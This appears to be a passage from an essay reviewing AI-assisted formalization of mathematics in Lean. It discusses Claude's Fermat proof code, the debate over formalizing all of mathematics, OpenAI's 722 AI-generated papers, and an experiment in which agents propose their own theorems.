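For people who can't read Lean, Prove2Me has a separate agent translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language. The agent doesn't see the original source, so it can't copy the intended meaning from it. In one example, about products of distinct whole numbers, the translation shows that the Lean version covers n = 0 and doesn't require n to be at least 3. The reader can then decide whether that matches the source.

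This makes checking easier, but someone still has to know what the theorem should say. *PaperFormalizer* leaves such decisions to the paper's author. Chen and colleagues also cite an audit of AI-written Lean in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful.

### Code that is hard to reuse

About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude how its proof compares with Buzzard's project and what might keep it out of Mathlib. The answer, printed in the longer account, lists serious problems:

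- The main results hold only in the special cases needed for Fermat's theorem. Mathlib would want the general versions.
- About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file, and more than 300 files contain their own copy of one basic lemma.
- The published code has no comments, and more than 900 files are longer than Mathlib allows.
- Updating to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.

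Much of the duplication arose because the agents proved each theorem in isolation, which let dozens of them work at once but gave them little reason to share small lemmas.

In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard says that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. Six weeks later, he was one of seven authors who wrote that the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value". These statements can both be true. The agents clearly built new theorems on their own earlier ones, or they couldn't have reached the final result, but other people may not want to build on code with restricted theorems and machine-generated names.

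### Is it worth formalizing everything quickly?

In the post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts in formalization respond to calls to formalize all of mathematics now that AI can do much of the work. They support the goal but oppose the hurry. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, checking it adds little, so a formalization is valuable only if people use it to do more mathematics.

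In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A group of mathematicians who were already working on this tried to clean up the AI's code for the eight-dimensional case, but found it more trouble than it was worth and threw it away. They are writing a better version, still with a lot of help from AI.

They also warn that a bad formalization is worse than none. Millions of dollars could go into libraries that nobody uses, and the effort could discourage good research and damage the norms that research depends on. The sphere-packing story supports the claim that such code can be useless to others, but it doesn't show that the code does harm, and the larger damage is their prediction.

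Taylor's experience suggests uses for formal verification that don't require a good library. A long paper on differential equations typically has five or six nearly independent parts, and an error in any of them can ruin the whole paper. Verifying one part lets the authors take more risks in the others. Checking a new theorem is useful even if nobody reads the code, because the theorem may be wrong. Avigad and colleagues accept that correctness mattered for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, although Bastounis and colleagues dispute whether its Lean proof matches the written one.

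A formal proof can also help people improve a theorem. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) describes a project led by Terence Tao that formalized a bound of 2K¹² on a quantity in combinatorics. Someone later found that changing a constant in the proof from 1/9 to 1/8 lowered the exponent to 11, and updating the formal proof seems to have been fairly easy.

Lee also observes that people who formalize by hand often look for a simpler argument because the original is so tedious to encode. If agents do the encoding, people lose that incentive. But agents may also find simplifications. *Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) reports that a system for formalizing research sometimes found simpler proofs and showed that parts of the original argument were unnecessary.

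The disagreement is smaller than it first appears because the two groups have different goals. Liehr and colleagues wrote their guide for mathematicians who want to verify their own results, and they say contributing to Mathlib is a separate goal. Avigad and colleagues want a large, carefully designed library that people and AI can use together. Building one takes far more human judgment than verifying a single result, and reviewers are already scarce. By mid-2026, Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting.

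### What do OpenAI's 722 papers show?

In all the projects so far, people already had a proof, but on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The 722 papers fall into 372 groups, each containing a solution or some progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking.

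The total number of problems attempted is useful because companies often leave it out. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results, each costing under $2,000, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems. This figure includes partial progress and depends on which problems OpenAI picked, so it isn't the rate at which the model solves open problems. More than half of the papers have no Lean code, which shows that OpenAI was willing to publish results it hadn't formalized. A failure to write Lean therefore probably doesn't explain why around 3,600 problems are missing. More likely, the model had no argument for most of them, or none that OpenAI considered good enough. For some of the missing problems, the model could still have found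 a correct argument that OpenAI didn't trust and that a Lean proof would have confirmed.

By the Xena Project's count, around 45% of the papers have Lean code, but that isn't a success rate for formalization, because OpenAI hasn't said which papers it tried to formalize. The rate is at most 45% if it tried all of them, but could be close to 100% if it tried only the ones that now have code. Excluding the files that don't state their paper's main theorem, about 38 of 290, would lower the 45% to roughly 39%.

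A paper may lack a Lean file because OpenAI never tried to formalize it or because the formalization wasn't finished in time. Hu's system, using a DeepSeek model, later completed the missing formal proofs for three of the collection's results in theoretical computer science. One of the proofs needed about a hundred auxiliary claims. Current models can therefore formalize at least those three results, but we don't know how many of the other papers would be as manageable.

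A result without a Lean file is not necessarily wrong, but the risk of error is higher. In its notes, OpenAI warns that some unformalized results may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The three papers that OpenAI has withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code. Formalizing them would probably have exposed the error before publication.

Formalization can also help earlier. Anthropic says Claude often writes Lean while working on a new result, and seems to use the partial proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations. If so, a model that is better at Lean may also find more correct arguments, and this effect wouldn't show up in a count of finished Lean files.

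### Can a model choose a theorem worth proving?

OpenAI's model worked on problems that it was given. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could come up with its own theorems in theoretical computer science, with three agents that all ran GPT-5.6 Sol:

- The planner reads 16 examples from their benchmark, FormalTCS, and proposes a new result.
- The formalizer states it in Lean. If the statement still doesn't compile after three rounds of error messages, the system discards it.
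- The judge translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language and rejects it if it doesn't seem new enough.

The agents produced 64 claims. Human experts removed those already known, and two experts assessed each of the others for novelty and value. Only 6 of the 64 survived both this review and the attempt to prove them in Lean. Wang and colleagues say most of the rest failed for lack of novelty and value, and conclude that the model has limited "research taste".

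Proving the claims was a smaller obstacle. The model proved a much larger share of the claims that experts approved than the 28.7% of the benchmark's theorems that the best model proved. Wang and colleagues suggest that claims are easier for a model to prove when they follow its own line of reasoning. The claims may also have been easier than the benchmark's theorems, since the planner had to propose results that seemed possible to formalize with Mathlib, and the experts judged whether a claim was interesting, not its difficulty.

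Translating the statement into Lean also causes less trouble here. The Lean version of a theorem from a paper has to match what the author meant, but when the model invents the theorem, the Lean statement can itself define the claim. If the formalizer slightly changes the planner's idea, the result is a different claim that the experts can still judge on its merits.

A better set-up might do better than 6 in 64. The agents' workspace started with only benchmark material, so they relied mostly on the model's memory to tell whether a result was already known. A literature search could have removed known results before the experts saw them, but it would have helped less with new claims that no expert thought worth proving.
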